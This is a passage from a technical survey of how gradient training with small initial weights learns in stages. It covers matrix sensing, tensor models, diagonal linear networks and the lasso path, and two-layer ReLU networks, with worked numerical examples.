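Before this work, the leading account of the same bias was based on the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which is commonly minimised as a convex substitute for rank. In 2017, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient flow from vanishingly small initial weights finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. They proved this for measurement matrices that commute with one another.

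Solutions with low rank often also have a small nuclear norm, so a test to distinguish the two needs a problem where the lowest-rank solution does not have the smallest nuclear norm. Li and colleagues built one with a 4 × 4 matrix in which question marks stand for the unobserved entries and R is any number above 1.

| Observed entries | Solution of smallest nuclear norm | Solution of rank one |
|---|---|---|
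| ? ? 1 R | R 1 1 R | 1 R 1 R |
| ? ? R ? | 1 R R 1 | R R² R R² |
| 1 R ? ? | 1 R R 1 | 1 R 1 R |
| R ? ? ? | R 1 1 R | R R² R R² |

The middle matrix has rank two and nuclear norm 4R, and the right-hand one has rank one and nuclear norm 2R² + 2. For R = 100 these norms are 400 and 20,002. The greedy algorithm fits all the observed entries with the rank-one matrix in one round, so the unconditional part of the theory applies. Gradient flow therefore converges to the rank-one matrix as the initialization shrinks, even though that matrix has the larger nuclear norm, so the conjecture is false in general.

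A smaller R gives a more practical example than R = 100. With R = 100, the two largest eigenvalues of −∇f(0) are 100.5 and 99.5, so by the estimate above, α would have to be around 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to keep the second component at a tenth of the first. With R = 2, the eigenvalues are 2.56 and 1.56, and an α of about 0.003 is enough. The nuclear norms are then 8 and 10, a much smaller gap than with R = 100, but the conjecture still fails.

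Razin and Cohen found another kind of failure in 2020, a completion problem in which training drives the norm towards infinity while the matrix stays close to rank one. The nuclear norm is still a useful prediction when the measurements are numerous and well spread. Minimising it then recovers a low-rank W\* exactly, as Recht, Fazel and Parrilo showed in 2010, and gradient descent from small initial weights recovers W\* too. The nuclear-norm and greedy accounts agree on the end point in this case, but only the greedy account describes the intermediate ranks.

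### Matrix sensing with every phase proved

Jin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Incremental Learning of Gradient Descent*, proved the whole sequence for this well-measured case. Their result also covers gradient descent with finite steps. The hidden matrix W\* is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, has low rank r, and its r nonzero eigenvalues are all different. The theorem makes three further assumptions:

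- The measurements have the restricted isometry property, which means that they preserve the squared size of every matrix of rank up to 2r + 1 to within a fraction δ. Here δ must be at most 10⁻¹²/(κ^4.5 r), where κ is the largest eigenvalue of W\* divided by the smallest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues (the gap between the last one and zero also counts).
- The start is αŪ for a fixed matrix Ū that has some component along each of the leading directions of W\*. A Gaussian random matrix satisfies this with high probability.
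- The learning rate is small compared with δ divided by the largest eigenvalue of W\*.

Let Zₛ be the matrix of rank at most s that fits the measurements best. If α is small enough, training approaches Z₁, Z₂, … in order, coming within a distance of each that shrinks as a power of α. Until training reaches Zₛ, the part of the weights beyond rank s vanishes as α goes to 0. If U has at least r columns, the last matrix visited is W\*. If it has r columns or fewer, gradient descent converges to the best solution with that many columns.

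The proof avoids the difficulty about how training approaches each saddle. For every rank s, Jin and colleagues restart the analysis from the beginning of training, so the argument does not depend on the direction in which training left Zₛ₋₁. They split the weights into a part that carries the s leading directions and a remainder. At first both parts grow as in power iteration. The weakest component of the leading part then keeps growing strictly faster than the remainder, until it reaches a fixed size while the remainder is still negligible. A final phase brings the leading part near Zₛ, where the loss restricted to rank s is well-behaved enough for gradient descent to converge.

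The theorem requires δ to be very small. The usual guarantee needs on the order of dr/δ² Gaussian measurements of a d × d matrix. With d = 50 and r = 5, the sizes that Jin and colleagues used in their simulations, that is more than 10²⁶ measurements, although a symmetric 50 × 50 matrix has only 1,275 free entries. The theorem therefore covers only measurements that are almost as informative as seeing the whole matrix. It doesn't cover matrix completion, because a matrix whose only nonzero entry is unobserved gives measurements of zero, which the assumption rules out.

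In the simulations, 1,000 to 2,000 measurements were enough to produce the staged pattern. With α = 0.001, gradient descent spent a long time near the rank-one part of the hidden matrix, then moved to the rank-two part, and so on up to rank five. With α = 1, the pattern did not appear. The constant in the theorem is probably far from the real threshold.

### Tensors, where chance decides the order

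A tensor is an array with any number of indices, and a matrix is a tensor of order two. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026) proves what path gradient flow takes from start to finish for tensors of order three or more. The model is a sum of H atoms, each the product of one vector per index. The target is diagonal, meaning it is a sum of p such products with strengths λ₁, λ₂, …, and for each index the p vectors are orthonormal.

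The difference from matrices comes from how small weights grow. Suppose that all of an atom's coordinates relevant to one target component of strength λ start at the same value αg, where g is random and positive. For a matrix, the coordinate z obeys dz/dt = λz and reaches size 1 at time (ln(1/α) − ln g)/λ. As α shrinks, ln g becomes negligible next to ln(1/α), so the strongest component always reaches size 1 first. For a tensor of order three, dz/dt = λz², and z would become infinite at time 1/(λαg). Changing α rescales all these times equally, so it doesn't change their order. For example, a component of strength 1 comes before one of strength 4 if its g is five times larger, however small α is.

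Each pair of an atom and a target component thus has an activation clock, the time at which the atom would become large in that component if the pair evolved alone. Yarotsky and colleagues prove that gradient flow follows these clocks in increasing order. At each clock's time, the atom learns the component unless one of them already belongs to an earlier pair. Suppose that atom A has clocks 2 and 3 for the first and second components, and atom B has clocks 4 and 7. A learns the first component at time 2. Nothing is learned at time 3, because A is already paired, or at time 4, because the first component is. B learns the second component at time 7. Because the components are orthogonal, earlier events don't reset the remaining clocks.

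The theorem holds for almost every Gaussian initialization, and away from the jump times the learned tensor converges to the sum of the components learned so far. If the model has H atoms and there are more than H components, it learns exactly H components, but not necessarily the H strongest. In matrix sensing, by contrast, Jin and colleagues prove that a model with too few columns ends at the best solution it can represent. Greedy incremental learning therefore doesn't guarantee that a model learns the most important components first.

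Power-law growth alone does not randomise the order. Linear networks with three weight matrices also leave the origin by power-law growth, yet in the theorem of Jacot and colleagues almost every starting point leads to the same first path, up to rotation.

Addition modulo p fits the theorem exactly when written as an array with a 1 wherever x + y = z modulo p. With complex weights, a Fourier transform makes this array diagonal, with p components of equal strength, so the order in which they are learned is purely random. Each step removes a fraction 1/p of the initial loss. When p and H are large and equal, the random steps average out, and the remaining loss follows the fixed curve 1/(1 + s), where s is rescaled time. The model trains on all p² input pairs, so the result does not address generalisation to unseen pairs. For real weights, pairs of frequencies form two-dimensional blocks, and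 Yarotsky and colleagues only conjecture that each block goes through several interleaved stages.

### Proved and conjectured paths

| Problem | Proved | Unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Fully observed matrix, general small start | Every rank, in order | |
| Matrix sensing with extremely small δ (Jin and colleagues) | Every rank, in order | The same for realistic numbers of measurements |
| Convex loss on UUᵀ, including matrix completion (Li and colleagues) | The first phase | That gradient flow approaches later saddles with a component along the best exit |
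| Linear network of any depth with a convex loss (Jacot and colleagues) | The path from the origin to rank one, with probability at least ½ for more than three weight matrices | All later saddles |
| Diagonal tensor of order three or more (Yarotsky and colleagues) | Every jump and its time | Tensors that are not diagonal, including real-weight modular addition |

The complete proofs all control the later stages by assuming full or nearly full observation for matrices and orthogonal components for tensors. For ordinary matrix completion, the evidence for the later stages still comes from simulations.

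The rank can also grow without the matrix visiting saddles. In *Incremental Learning in Mirror Flows*, Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien (2026) study mirror flow, a relative of gradient flow, on matrices without negative eigenvalues. The rank rises step by step, but the matrix keeps moving between the steps.

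## Diagonal linear networks: the full jump process

For ordinary data, a proof of every jump exists only for a simpler model, the diagonal linear network. This model is a linear regression with prediction β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, where each coefficient is the product of two trainable weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. Viewed as a network, it has one hidden neuron per input feature. Neuron i multiplies xᵢ by vᵢ and has output weight uᵢ. It receives no other input, so the matrix of input weights is diagonal. The loss L(β) is the same squared loss as before.

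Theorists use the model because it is nearly the smallest one that learns in stages. Nishiyama and Imaizumi, in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, note that its output is linear in the input while its training is nonlinear, and that it shows both an implicit bias and incremental learning. The loss L is convex in the coefficients β, so ordinary regression has no saddles, and every plateau comes from the products of weights that form β. The model also allows correlated features, and then each jump changes the gradients of the remaining coefficients. Gissin and colleagues had studied a version with shared weights, but only for coefficients that don't interact.

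### From weights to a mirror flow

Let cᵢ = −∂L/∂βᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ rₖxₖᵢ, where r is the residual. This number measures how strongly feature i correlates with whatever the network has not yet fitted. Gradient flow on the weights gives

duᵢ/dt = cᵢvᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = cᵢuᵢ,

so uᵢ² − vᵢ² stays constant. Pesme and Flammarion start every uᵢ at √2·α and every vᵢ at zero, so all coefficients start at exactly zero and the constant is 2α². (From a balanced start, with uᵢ² = vᵢ², no coefficient could ever change sign.) Eliminating the weights leaves an equation for β alone,

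dβᵢ/dt = 2√(βᵢ² + α⁴) · cᵢ,

and dividing by the square root turns it into

d/dt [½ arcsinh(βᵢ/α²)] = cᵢ.

This is a mirror flow, in which a transformed copy of the coefficients moves along the negative gradient of the loss and the inverse transformation recovers the coefficients. The transformation is the gradient of a convex function φ_α, called the potential.

The potential depends on the initialisation scale α. For large α, the lazy regime, it is approximately Σ βᵢ²/(4α²), and each coefficient moves at rate 2α²cᵢ, as in ordinary regression. For small α it is approximately ln(1/α) · Σ |βᵢ|, a multiple of the l1 norm. Woodworth and colleagues showed in 2020 that when there are many interpolators, the flow ends at the one with the smallest φ_α. For a single training example with input (1, 2) and target 2, a large α leads to coefficients near (0.4, 0.8), which have the smallest sum of squares.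 As α approaches zero, the solution approaches (0, 1), which has the smallest l1 norm and uses only one feature.

### The rule for the jumps

The result of Woodworth and colleagues describes only the end point. Pesme and Flammarion describe the whole path, using accelerated time τ = t/ln(1/α). Define the accumulated gradient gᵢ(τ) as the integral of cᵢ over accelerated time from 0 to τ. The mirror equation then becomes

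βᵢ = α² sinh(2gᵢ ln(1/α)), so that |βᵢ| ≈ ½α^(2(1−|gᵢ|)) once |gᵢ| is clearly above zero.

If |gᵢ| is below 1, the exponent is positive and βᵢ vanishes as α → 0. If |gᵢ| stayed above 1, βᵢ would grow without bound, but the coefficients remain bounded. So in the limit gᵢ stays in [−1, 1], and βᵢ can be positive only while gᵢ = 1 and negative only while gᵢ = −1.

These conditions determine the path completely. Starting from β = 0 and g = 0, one can compute it as follows:

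1. Compute every cᵢ at the current saddle. While β stands still, each gᵢ moves at the constant speed cᵢ.
2. Find the first moment at which some gᵢ would leave the interval. This is the next jump time.
3. Update g to that moment.
4. Minimise L(β) subject to βᵢ ≥ 0 where gᵢ = 1, βᵢ ≤ 0 where gᵢ = −1, and βᵢ = 0 everywhere else. The minimiser is the next saddle.
5. Stop if every cᵢ is zero, and otherwise return to step 1.

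Step 4 needs the sign constraints because g is continuous. For a coefficient to change from positive to negative, gᵢ must move from 1 to −1. This takes accelerated time, so it cannot happen during a jump, which takes none. Each point the procedure visits minimises the loss over its own nonzero coefficients, and every critical point of the network with this property is either a saddle or a global minimum.

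The loss falls at every jump, and the procedure stops after finitely many steps at the minimiser of L with the smallest l1 norm. The reason for the l1 norm takes only a few lines. Every gradient is a combination of the input vectors, so g is one too, and g therefore has the same inner product with all minimisers of L, since they make identical predictions. If β is the final point and β′ another minimiser, then

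‖β‖₁ = ⟨g, β⟩ = ⟨g, β′⟩ ≤ ‖β′‖₁,

where the last step uses |gᵢ| ≤ 1.

Pesme and Flammarion prove that gradient flow converges to this jump process, uniformly on any closed time interval that contains no jump. Their only assumption on the data is that the features are in general position, which holds with probability 1 for data from a continuous distribution. The speed of β in accelerated time becomes infinite at the jumps, so they replace time with time plus distance travelled. With this new time variable, the speed never exceeds 1, which is enough to extract a limiting path. This path includes the curve that the coefficients follow during each jump.

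Burger, Möller, Benning and Osher had published this procedure in 2013 as the adaptive inverse scale space method, which recovers sparse signals. Pesme and Flammarion learned of that work after submitting their paper. Their paper adds that plain gradient flow on a product of weights carries out the procedure, although no one designed it to.

### Two features by hand

With two uncorrelated features, each with mean square 1, XᵀX/n is the identity matrix. If the true coefficients are (2, 1), then c = (2, 1) at the origin, so g₁ reaches 1 at time 0.5 and the first coefficient jumps to 2. This jump doesn't affect c₂, so g₂ reaches 1 at time 1. The two independent neurons in the background section follow the same jump process.

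If the off-diagonal entries of XᵀX/n are instead 0.5 and everything else stays the same, then c = (2.5, 2) at the origin, because each entry of c now includes part of the other feature's effect. The first coefficient activates at time 0.4 and jumps to 2.5, which is too high. By then g₂ is 0.8, but the jump lowers c₂ to 0.75, so g₂ takes another 0.27 units of time to reach 1. At time 0.67 the second coefficient jumps to 1 and the first falls from 2.5 to 2.

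Correlated features with different variances can do something stranger. Pesme and Flammarion's own example has two data points, true coefficients (−0.2, 2), and XᵀX with diagonal entries 1 and 0.1 and off-diagonal entries 0.2. (The paper prints −0.2 in place of 0.1, but the saddles it lists require 0.1.) Dividing by n = 2, as their loss does, gives this path:

| Accelerated time | Coefficients | c at this point | g at the end of the wait | Loss |
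|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | (0, 0) | (0.1, 0.08) | (1, 0.8) | 0.07 |
| 10 to 13.3 | (0.2, 0) | (0, 0.06) | (1, 1) | 0.06 |
| 13.3 to 46.7 | (0, 1.6) | (−0.06, 0) | (−1, 1) | 0.006 |
| from 46.7 | (−0.2, 2) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) | 0 |

The first feature initially seems to have a positive effect because it correlates with the second. When the second feature activates at time 13.3, the best fit would need a negative first coefficient, but g₁ is still at 1, so the coefficient can only drop to zero. It stays at zero while g₁ moves from 1 to −1, then becomes negative. The number of active coefficients goes 0, 1, 1, 2.

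Here the first feature activated before the second, although it cut the loss only from 0.07 to 0.06 and the second alone would have cut it to 0.006. The order depends on the gradient at the origin, and a feature with a small variance has a small gradient even if it could explain most of the target. So even in this model, the network does not always learn the most useful feature first.

With more features, Pesme and Flammarion found cases in which several coefficients activate together or switch off together. They also show that this doesn't happen if a sparse vector fits the data exactly, the features are nearly uncorrelated in the sense of the restricted isometry property, and the nonzero coefficients differ enough in size. Under these conditions, the coefficients activate one at a time, largest first, and none switches off. Coefficient βᵢ activates at a time close to 1/|βᵢ|.

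Because gradients accumulate, what happens at each saddle depends on all of the training before it. Suppose that after some jump one dormant coefficient has g = 0.9 and c = 0.1, and another has g = 0 and c = 0.5. The second offers the steeper descent, but the first activates sooner, after 1 unit of time instead of 2. Pesme and Flammarion use this to show that training needn't leave a saddle in the direction of most negative curvature, contrary to a common belief. In this model, always leaving in that direction would reproduce orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method for sparse regression that needn't end at the smallest l1 norm. The greedy low-rank procedure of Li and colleagues uses the same kind of rule, starting each phase with a new push along the steepest direction. Their assumption about how gradient flow approaches later saddles is therefore restrictive and can fail in the diagonal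 case.

### The lasso path

A similar procedure in statistics, the lasso, minimises L(β) + λ‖β‖₁, where a larger penalty λ sets more coefficients to zero. As λ falls, the solution traces a continuous path, which the LARS algorithm (least angle regression) computes by finding the values of λ at which features enter or leave the model.

In a lasso solution, cᵢ equals λ times the sign of the coefficient for every nonzero coefficient, and |cᵢ| ≤ λ for the others. In the diagonal network, the same conditions hold for gᵢ/τ, the average of cᵢ over training so far, with 1/τ in place of λ. Because these conditions apply to an average, the network jumps where the lasso moves continuously, and its next step depends on its history, whereas LARS can start from any point on its path.

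Since the loss is quadratic, the average of cᵢ over time equals cᵢ evaluated at the average of β, which suggests comparing the averaged trajectory with the lasso. Berthier (2025), in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, proves that in the limit α → 0, the average of β up to accelerated time τ minimises the lasso objective with λ = 1/τ, provided that each lasso coefficient, multiplied by 1/λ, changes monotonically as λ falls. For the example with off-diagonal entries of 0.5, the average at time 1 is (1.33, 0.33), and the lasso with penalty 1 gives the same numbers.

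The example with the switching coefficient does not meet the condition. At time 30 the first coefficient is zero in both the network and the lasso solution, but the average still includes the early period when it was 0.2. The averaged coefficients are (0.022, 0.889) and the lasso's are (0, 0.933), but the lasso objective at the average is only about 1.4 per cent above its minimum. This fits Berthier's simulations and his general result, which bounds the gap by the amount of non-monotone movement. Of his 1,000 random problems with three examples and four features, 76 per cent met the condition. In the problems he plotted, the gap stayed below 4 per cent and was about ten times smaller where the condition held.

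Berthier concludes that stopping training early acts as regularisation, with the stopping time playing the role of 1/λ. This holds for sparsity, but a network stopped early is not a lasso solution. At time 0.5 in the correlated example, the network's coefficients are (2.5, 0) and the lasso's are (0.5, 0), because the lasso shrinks the coefficients it keeps, while the network fits its active features fully. Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien note that statisticians value the inverse scale space method for this lack of shrinkage.

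### The earlier theorem for anti-correlated features

According to Pesme and Flammarion, Berthier was the first to prove convergence to a piecewise constant process in this family, in *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2022). His coefficients are θᵢ = uᵢ²/4, so they can't be negative. He assumes that every feature correlates positively with the target and that no two features correlate positively with each other. Together these assumptions imply that there are at least as many examples as features, so the theorem doesn't cover problems with many interpolators. They also make every coefficient increase throughout training, so none can switch off.

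The flow is then dθᵢ/dt = θᵢ(rᵢ − Σⱼ Mᵢⱼθⱼ), where M = XᵀX and r = Xᵀy. Biologists know these as the Lotka–Volterra equations, here for species that help one another and start from tiny populations. Berthier tracks the exponent wᵢ defined by θᵢ = ε^wᵢ, where ε is the size of the start. When every coefficient starts at ε, wᵢ starts at 1 and falls towards 0, so it is the distance that Pesme and Flammarion's gᵢ still has to travel. The equation for wᵢ is linear in θ, and integrating it gives, in the limit,

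w = 1 − τr + Mz, with w ≥ 0, z ≥ 0 and wᵢzᵢ = 0 for every i,

where z is the integral of θ over accelerated time. This is a linear complementarity problem, and under the assumptions it has exactly one solution. The limit of w is therefore unique, and it determines which coefficients are active at each time. To show that θ itself settles at the right saddle between jumps, Berthier uses a function from the Lotka–Volterra literature that almost decreases along the flow.

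This approach gives a formula for the total training time. With equal starting values, the network reaches the minimum at accelerated time maxᵢ (M⁻¹1)ᵢ/(M⁻¹r)ᵢ, where 1 is the vector of ones. In a simulation with five examples and four features, the last coefficient to activate caused the largest drop in the loss and ended up second largest, so late features can matter a great deal even when no coefficient ever switches off.

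### General mirror flows and deeper networks

Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien extend the argument to any mirror flow that has a convex quadratic loss and starts near the boundary of the region where its potential is finite. For non-negative coefficients, this boundary consists of the points where some coefficient is zero. After rescaling, the potential flattens to zero inside the region and stays infinite outside it. At each moment, the limiting flow minimises the loss over a set of permitted solutions determined by the accumulated gradient. For a diagonal network, the sign constraints in step 4 above define this set.

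Their theorem covers diagonal networks with more features than examples and needs no general position assumption, but its conclusion is weaker. The loss and its gradient converge only on average over time, and where several coefficient vectors fit equally well, the theorem doesn't select one.

The more general view also shows that the diagonal case is special. With separate coefficients, the permitted set changes only when a whole coefficient enters or leaves, so the flow stands still in between. In the matrix example, the permitted set is a subspace that can rotate gradually, so the matrix keeps moving between increases in rank. Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien warn against extrapolating from diagonal networks to matrix factorisation or other architectures. The dispute over the nuclear norm, the natural matrix version of the l1 norm, is a good reason to take the warning seriously.

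Depth also changes the end point. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies coefficients that are products of three or more weights, which start at s times a fixed set of values. With three weights, a dormant coefficient takes a time of about D/(s|cᵢ|) to grow, where the distance D depends only on those fixed values. If they are √2, √2 and 1, D is an integral of 1/(1 + x²), equal to π/4 for growth in the positive direction and 3π/4 in the negative direction. This coefficient therefore takes three times as long to become negative as to become positive under an equally strong gradient.

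These distances replace the thresholds of ±1 in the procedure, and they stay different however small s becomes. The final solution minimises a modified l1 norm that weights each coefficient by its distance. In the case just described, a negative coefficient is weighted three times as heavily as a positive one. With two weights per coefficient, the distances are all equal and the solution minimises the ordinary l1 norm. In a small problem from Zhao and colleagues, with two examples and four features, ordinary l1 minimisation selects features 3 and 4, but halving the weight on feature 1 in the norm changes the selection to features 1 and 4. Both solutions are sparse, but in a deep diagonal network the random start can determine which features the solution uses. Chance matters in a similar way in the tensor model of Yarotsky and colleagues because of its power-law growth.

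Pesme and Flammarion had noted that deeper networks keep the ordinary l1 norm when all layers start equal, so the change comes from generic starting values. Zhao and colleagues' theorem also covers two-layer networks whose coefficients are more general functions of their weights. They show that the trajectory passes arbitrarily close to every saddle on the procedure's list, but don't give the jump times. Boix-Adsera, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, move further from regression by letting the products uᵢvᵢ enter a nonlinear model. They prove that each stage adds at most one active coordinate, but need stronger assumptions about the trajectory.

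### Selection without formation

Nearly all of these results concern limits, and the experiments use extremely small initializations to approximate them. Pesme and Flammarion's main figure uses α = 10⁻¹²⁰, and Zhao and colleagues started at 10⁻⁶⁰ with high-precision arithmetic. By the formula for dormant coefficients, a coefficient with g = 0.8 has size 0.00005 when α = 10⁻¹⁰ but about 0.08 when α = 0.01, so the stages overlap at ordinary scales. Pesme and Flammarion do not prove a rate of convergence, and they report that the match gets worse quickly after each saddle.

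The theorems also assume gradient flow, under which a coefficient must return to its original tiny scale to change sign. In the experiment of Zhao and colleagues, which used gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, one coefficient changed sign without doing so, because finite steps don't preserve quantities like uᵢ² − vᵢ² exactly. Sign descent moves every weight at the same speed, so it removes the growth in proportion to size that causes the long waits.

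A more basic limit is that the user supplies the features. Each hidden neuron is tied to one input coordinate, so only its sign is undetermined while it is dormant, and the model has no counterpart to early alignment. The theorems on diagonal networks therefore explain how training selects among existing features, in what order and with what final bias. Explaining how a network forms features that were not in its input requires models in which the neurons' weight vectors can change direction.

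## ReLU networks: a theorem in which neurons activate one at a time

In a two-layer ReLU network, the neurons' weight vectors can turn as well as grow. *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly, 2018) first described early alignment in such networks, a phase in which small weight vectors turn towards a few shared directions before the loss has changed noticeably. Most proofs about ReLU networks with small initial weights start from this phase.

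### Why direction settles before size

Let w be a neuron's input weights and a its output weight, and let the start be balanced, so that |a| = ‖w‖ throughout training. The sign of a then never changes. Write s for that sign, u for the direction of w (a vector of length 1), and

D = (1/n) Σ rₖxₖ, summed over the examples with w·xₖ > 0.

D is the average of the inputs that activate the neuron, weighted by how far the network still is from each target. Gradient flow gives dw/dt = aD and da/dt = D·w, and separating length from direction turns this into

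d ln‖w‖/dt = s D·u and du/dt = s(D − (D·u)u).

Neither right-hand side contains ‖w‖, so the turning ends early in the plateau, while growth to size 1 takes about ln(1/α)/‖D‖.

Suppose s = 1, D is constant with length 1, and the neuron starts with length 0.000001 at an angle of 80 degrees to D. The part of w perpendicular to D stays constant while the part along D grows. After 5 units of time, the angle has fallen to 0.65 degrees, but the length is only 0.00009. The neuron needs about 9 more units to reach length 1.

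With ReLU neurons, D depends on which examples activate the neuron. The conditions w·xₖ = 0 divide the space of directions into cones, and D is constant inside each cone while the whole network is dormant. Maennel and colleagues define G(u) = u·D(u) on the unit sphere. Neurons with a positive output weight move uphill on G and those with a negative one move downhill, so they gather around its local maxima and minima, called extremal vectors. Each cone contains at most one extremal vector, and often none. The number and position of these vectors depend on the data, not on the number of neurons, so a network of any width ends the phase with its neurons bunched around the same small set of directions.

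Maennel and colleagues noticed the effect when they trained 200 neurons to fit five one-dimensional inputs whose target values alternated between 1 and 0. From small weights, the network usually joined the points with straight segments, while larger starting weights gave a more irregular curve. They argued that, in the limit α → 0, a network of any width can converge to only finitely many functions for given training data. Each of these functions can also be reached by adding one tiny neuron at a time and training to convergence after each addition. Since an aligned neuron grows as e^(‖D‖t), the neurons with the largest ‖D‖ become active first.

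Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, regard the 2018 treatment of alignment as heuristic and give a quantitative proof. By a time proportional to ln(1/α), which can be any small enough fraction of the plateau's length, nearly every neuron has either aligned with an extremal vector or no longer activates on any example. The threshold below which α must lie depends on the data but not on the network's width. The theorem assumes that G has no saddle points, because neurons can turn arbitrarily slowly near a saddle point.

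### Orthogonal inputs and two jumps

These results describe the first plateau. After the first drop in the loss, every dormant neuron gets a new D, and in general the active neurons also keep turning while they grow. Orthogonal inputs remove most of this difficulty. If the inputs have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, a neuron's response to example k obeys

d(w·xₖ)/dt = a rₖ/n if w·xₖ > 0, and 0 if w·xₖ < 0.

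A neuron that doesn't respond to an example at the start therefore never will. If it does respond, but its output weight has the opposite sign to the label, the response shrinks until it reaches zero or another neuron has fitted the example. So a neuron can help to fit only its matching examples, which are those that it responds to at the start and whose labels have the same sign as its output weight. The random initial weights determine which examples these are.

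Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, used this structure to follow training to the end. They assume that at least one neuron matches every example with a positive label and at least one matches every example with a negative label. Let D₊ be the sum of yₖxₖ/n over the positive labels and D₋ the same sum over the negative ones, and suppose that D₊ is longer. Early alignment turns the neurons that match all positive labels towards D₊. The sum q of their squared lengths then approximately follows

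dq/dt = 2(‖D₊‖ − q/n)q.

This is the logistic equation that governs a single mode of a linear network. At about time ln(1/α)/‖D₊‖, these neurons fit all the positive labels. The weights then stay near a saddle until about ln(1/α)/‖D₋‖, when the neurons that match all negative labels grow and bring the loss to zero. In accelerated time, the jumps come at 1/‖D₊‖ and 1/‖D₋‖. Boursier and colleagues tested this with 60 neurons and two examples for which D₊ is twice as long as D₋. Gradient descent left the origin after about 5,000 steps and the intermediate saddle after about 11,000, a ratio close to the predicted value of two.

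The same theorem shows that, as α → 0, the end point of training approaches an interpolator with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. A balanced neuron that fits a group of labels alone adds √(Σ yₖ²) to half the squared norm of the weights. If two neurons split the group, they add √A + √B, where A and B are the sums of the squared labels that each neuron fits. This is more than the √(A + B) that a single neuron would add. A neuron's output has only one sign, so the solution with the smallest norm uses one direction for all the positive labels and another for all the negative ones, and the two jumps produce this solution.

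A function with a smaller norm can look more complicated. In the two-example experiment, a straight line would have fitted the data, but the network learned a function with two kinks, which has a smaller norm. This result is contrary to an earlier conjecture that training finds a linear solution whenever one exists.

The assumption about matching neurons is demanding, because a random neuron matches all n₊ positive labels with probability 2^−(n₊+1), which is about one in 8.6 billion for 32 positive labels. The number of neurons needed therefore grows exponentially with the number of examples, as *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) also notes. Boursier and colleagues expected narrower networks to pass through more saddles, one for each kink in the final function.

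### The jump process for narrower networks

Town and colleagues proved a version of this prediction. They study gradient flow on the squared loss under four assumptions:

- The inputs are orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and are at right angles.
- A response w·xₖ that reaches zero stays at zero. This matches common software, which sets the slope of the ReLU at zero to zero.
- Every neuron starts with |a| = ‖w‖ = α, in a random direction and with a random output sign.
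- Every example matches at least one neuron, every neuron has at least one matching example, and no two neurons have the same matching examples. The labels are nonzero, and there is never a tie over which neuron activates next.

The proof tracks each neuron's norm through an exponent ℓ, defined by ‖w‖ = (1/α)^ℓ. The exponent is −1 at the start and 0 when the norm reaches 1. In accelerated time, the exponent of an aligned, dormant neuron rises at the constant speed ‖D‖. This exponent corresponds to the accumulated gradient in Pesme and Flammarion's theorem on diagonal networks, which starts at 0 and must reach 1 or −1.

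The limiting path then follows from a short procedure, Algorithm 1 in the paper, which needs only the data and the initial weights:

1. List the matching examples of every neuron and set every exponent to −1.
2. For each dormant neuron, compute D from its matching examples that the network has not yet fitted. Its length is √(Σ yₖ²)/n.
3. Let every dormant exponent rise at speed ‖D‖ until one reaches 0. This is the next jump time.
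4. Give that neuron the weights that fit all its remaining matching examples exactly, and cross those examples off.
5. Keep the other exponents where they are and return to step 2. Stop when no dormant neuron has an unfitted matching example.

Town and colleagues prove that, as α → 0, gradient flow converges to this piecewise constant path, uniformly on any closed and bounded set of times that contains no jump. Each jump activates exactly one neuron. Unlike the coefficients of a diagonal network, an active neuron here never switches off.

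Suppose there are three examples, with labels 3, 4 and 1. Neuron A responds to examples 1 and 2, neuron B responds to examples 2 and 3, and both have positive output weights. A's exponent rises at speed √(3² + 4²)/3 = 1.667, and B's at √(4² + 1²)/3 = 1.374.

| Accelerated time | Exponent of A | Exponent of B | Examples fitted | Loss from this time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | none | 4.33 |
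| 0.6 | 0 | −0.175 | 1 and 2 | 0.167 |
| 1.126 | 0 | 0 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0 |

At time 0.6, A activates and fits examples 1 and 2. Only example 3 is left for B, so B's speed drops to 1/3, and it covers the remaining 0.175 in 0.526 units of time. If B had to start again from −1 at the new saddle, it would need 3 units. B grew mostly during the first plateau, driven mainly by example 2, which A then fitted. The exponent retains this growth at the new saddle, as the accumulated gradient does in a diagonal network.

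Half the squared norm of the final weights is 5 for A plus 1 for B, or 6 in total, while the smallest possible value is √(3² + 4² + 1²) = 5.10. Suppose we add a neuron C that responds to all three examples and also has a positive output weight. Its exponent rises at speed 1.700, so it activates at time 0.588, just before A would have, and fits all three examples in one jump. A and B then never activate, and the norm is the smallest possible. The 2022 theorem assumes this situation.

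### Three phases around each jump

The proof is by induction on the saddles and divides the time around each jump into three phases. In the slow growth phase, each dormant neuron stays aligned with its own D while its exponent increases, and the weights as a whole hardly change. This phase ends when the next neuron to activate reaches size α^ε, where ε is small and can be chosen freely.

During the rapid fitting phase, this neuron grows to its final size in a very short stretch of accelerated time. It still responds to examples that other neurons have already fitted, so it could disturb the fit on those examples. In the worked example, when B starts to grow, it still responds slightly to example 2, which A has already fitted. This response is of order α^0.175, which vanishes as α → 0 but is still about 0.09 for α = 10⁻⁶. Town and colleagues use the loss on the fitted examples to bound how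 far the new neuron can turn towards them, and use this bound to show that the neuron keeps its direction.

In the realignment phase, the remaining dormant neurons turn towards their new D. After A activates, for instance, B has to turn by 76 degrees, from a direction dominated by example 2 to the direction of example 3. In the limit, realignment takes no accelerated time, and slow growth then resumes.

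In their experiment with six neurons and 64 examples, Town and colleagues ran Algorithm 1 separately from training to predict the jump times, and the loss dropped at those times. This is a good test of the timing but not of the theorem's condition on width, because six random neurons would on average leave about 11 of the 64 examples without a match.

### How many neurons the network needs

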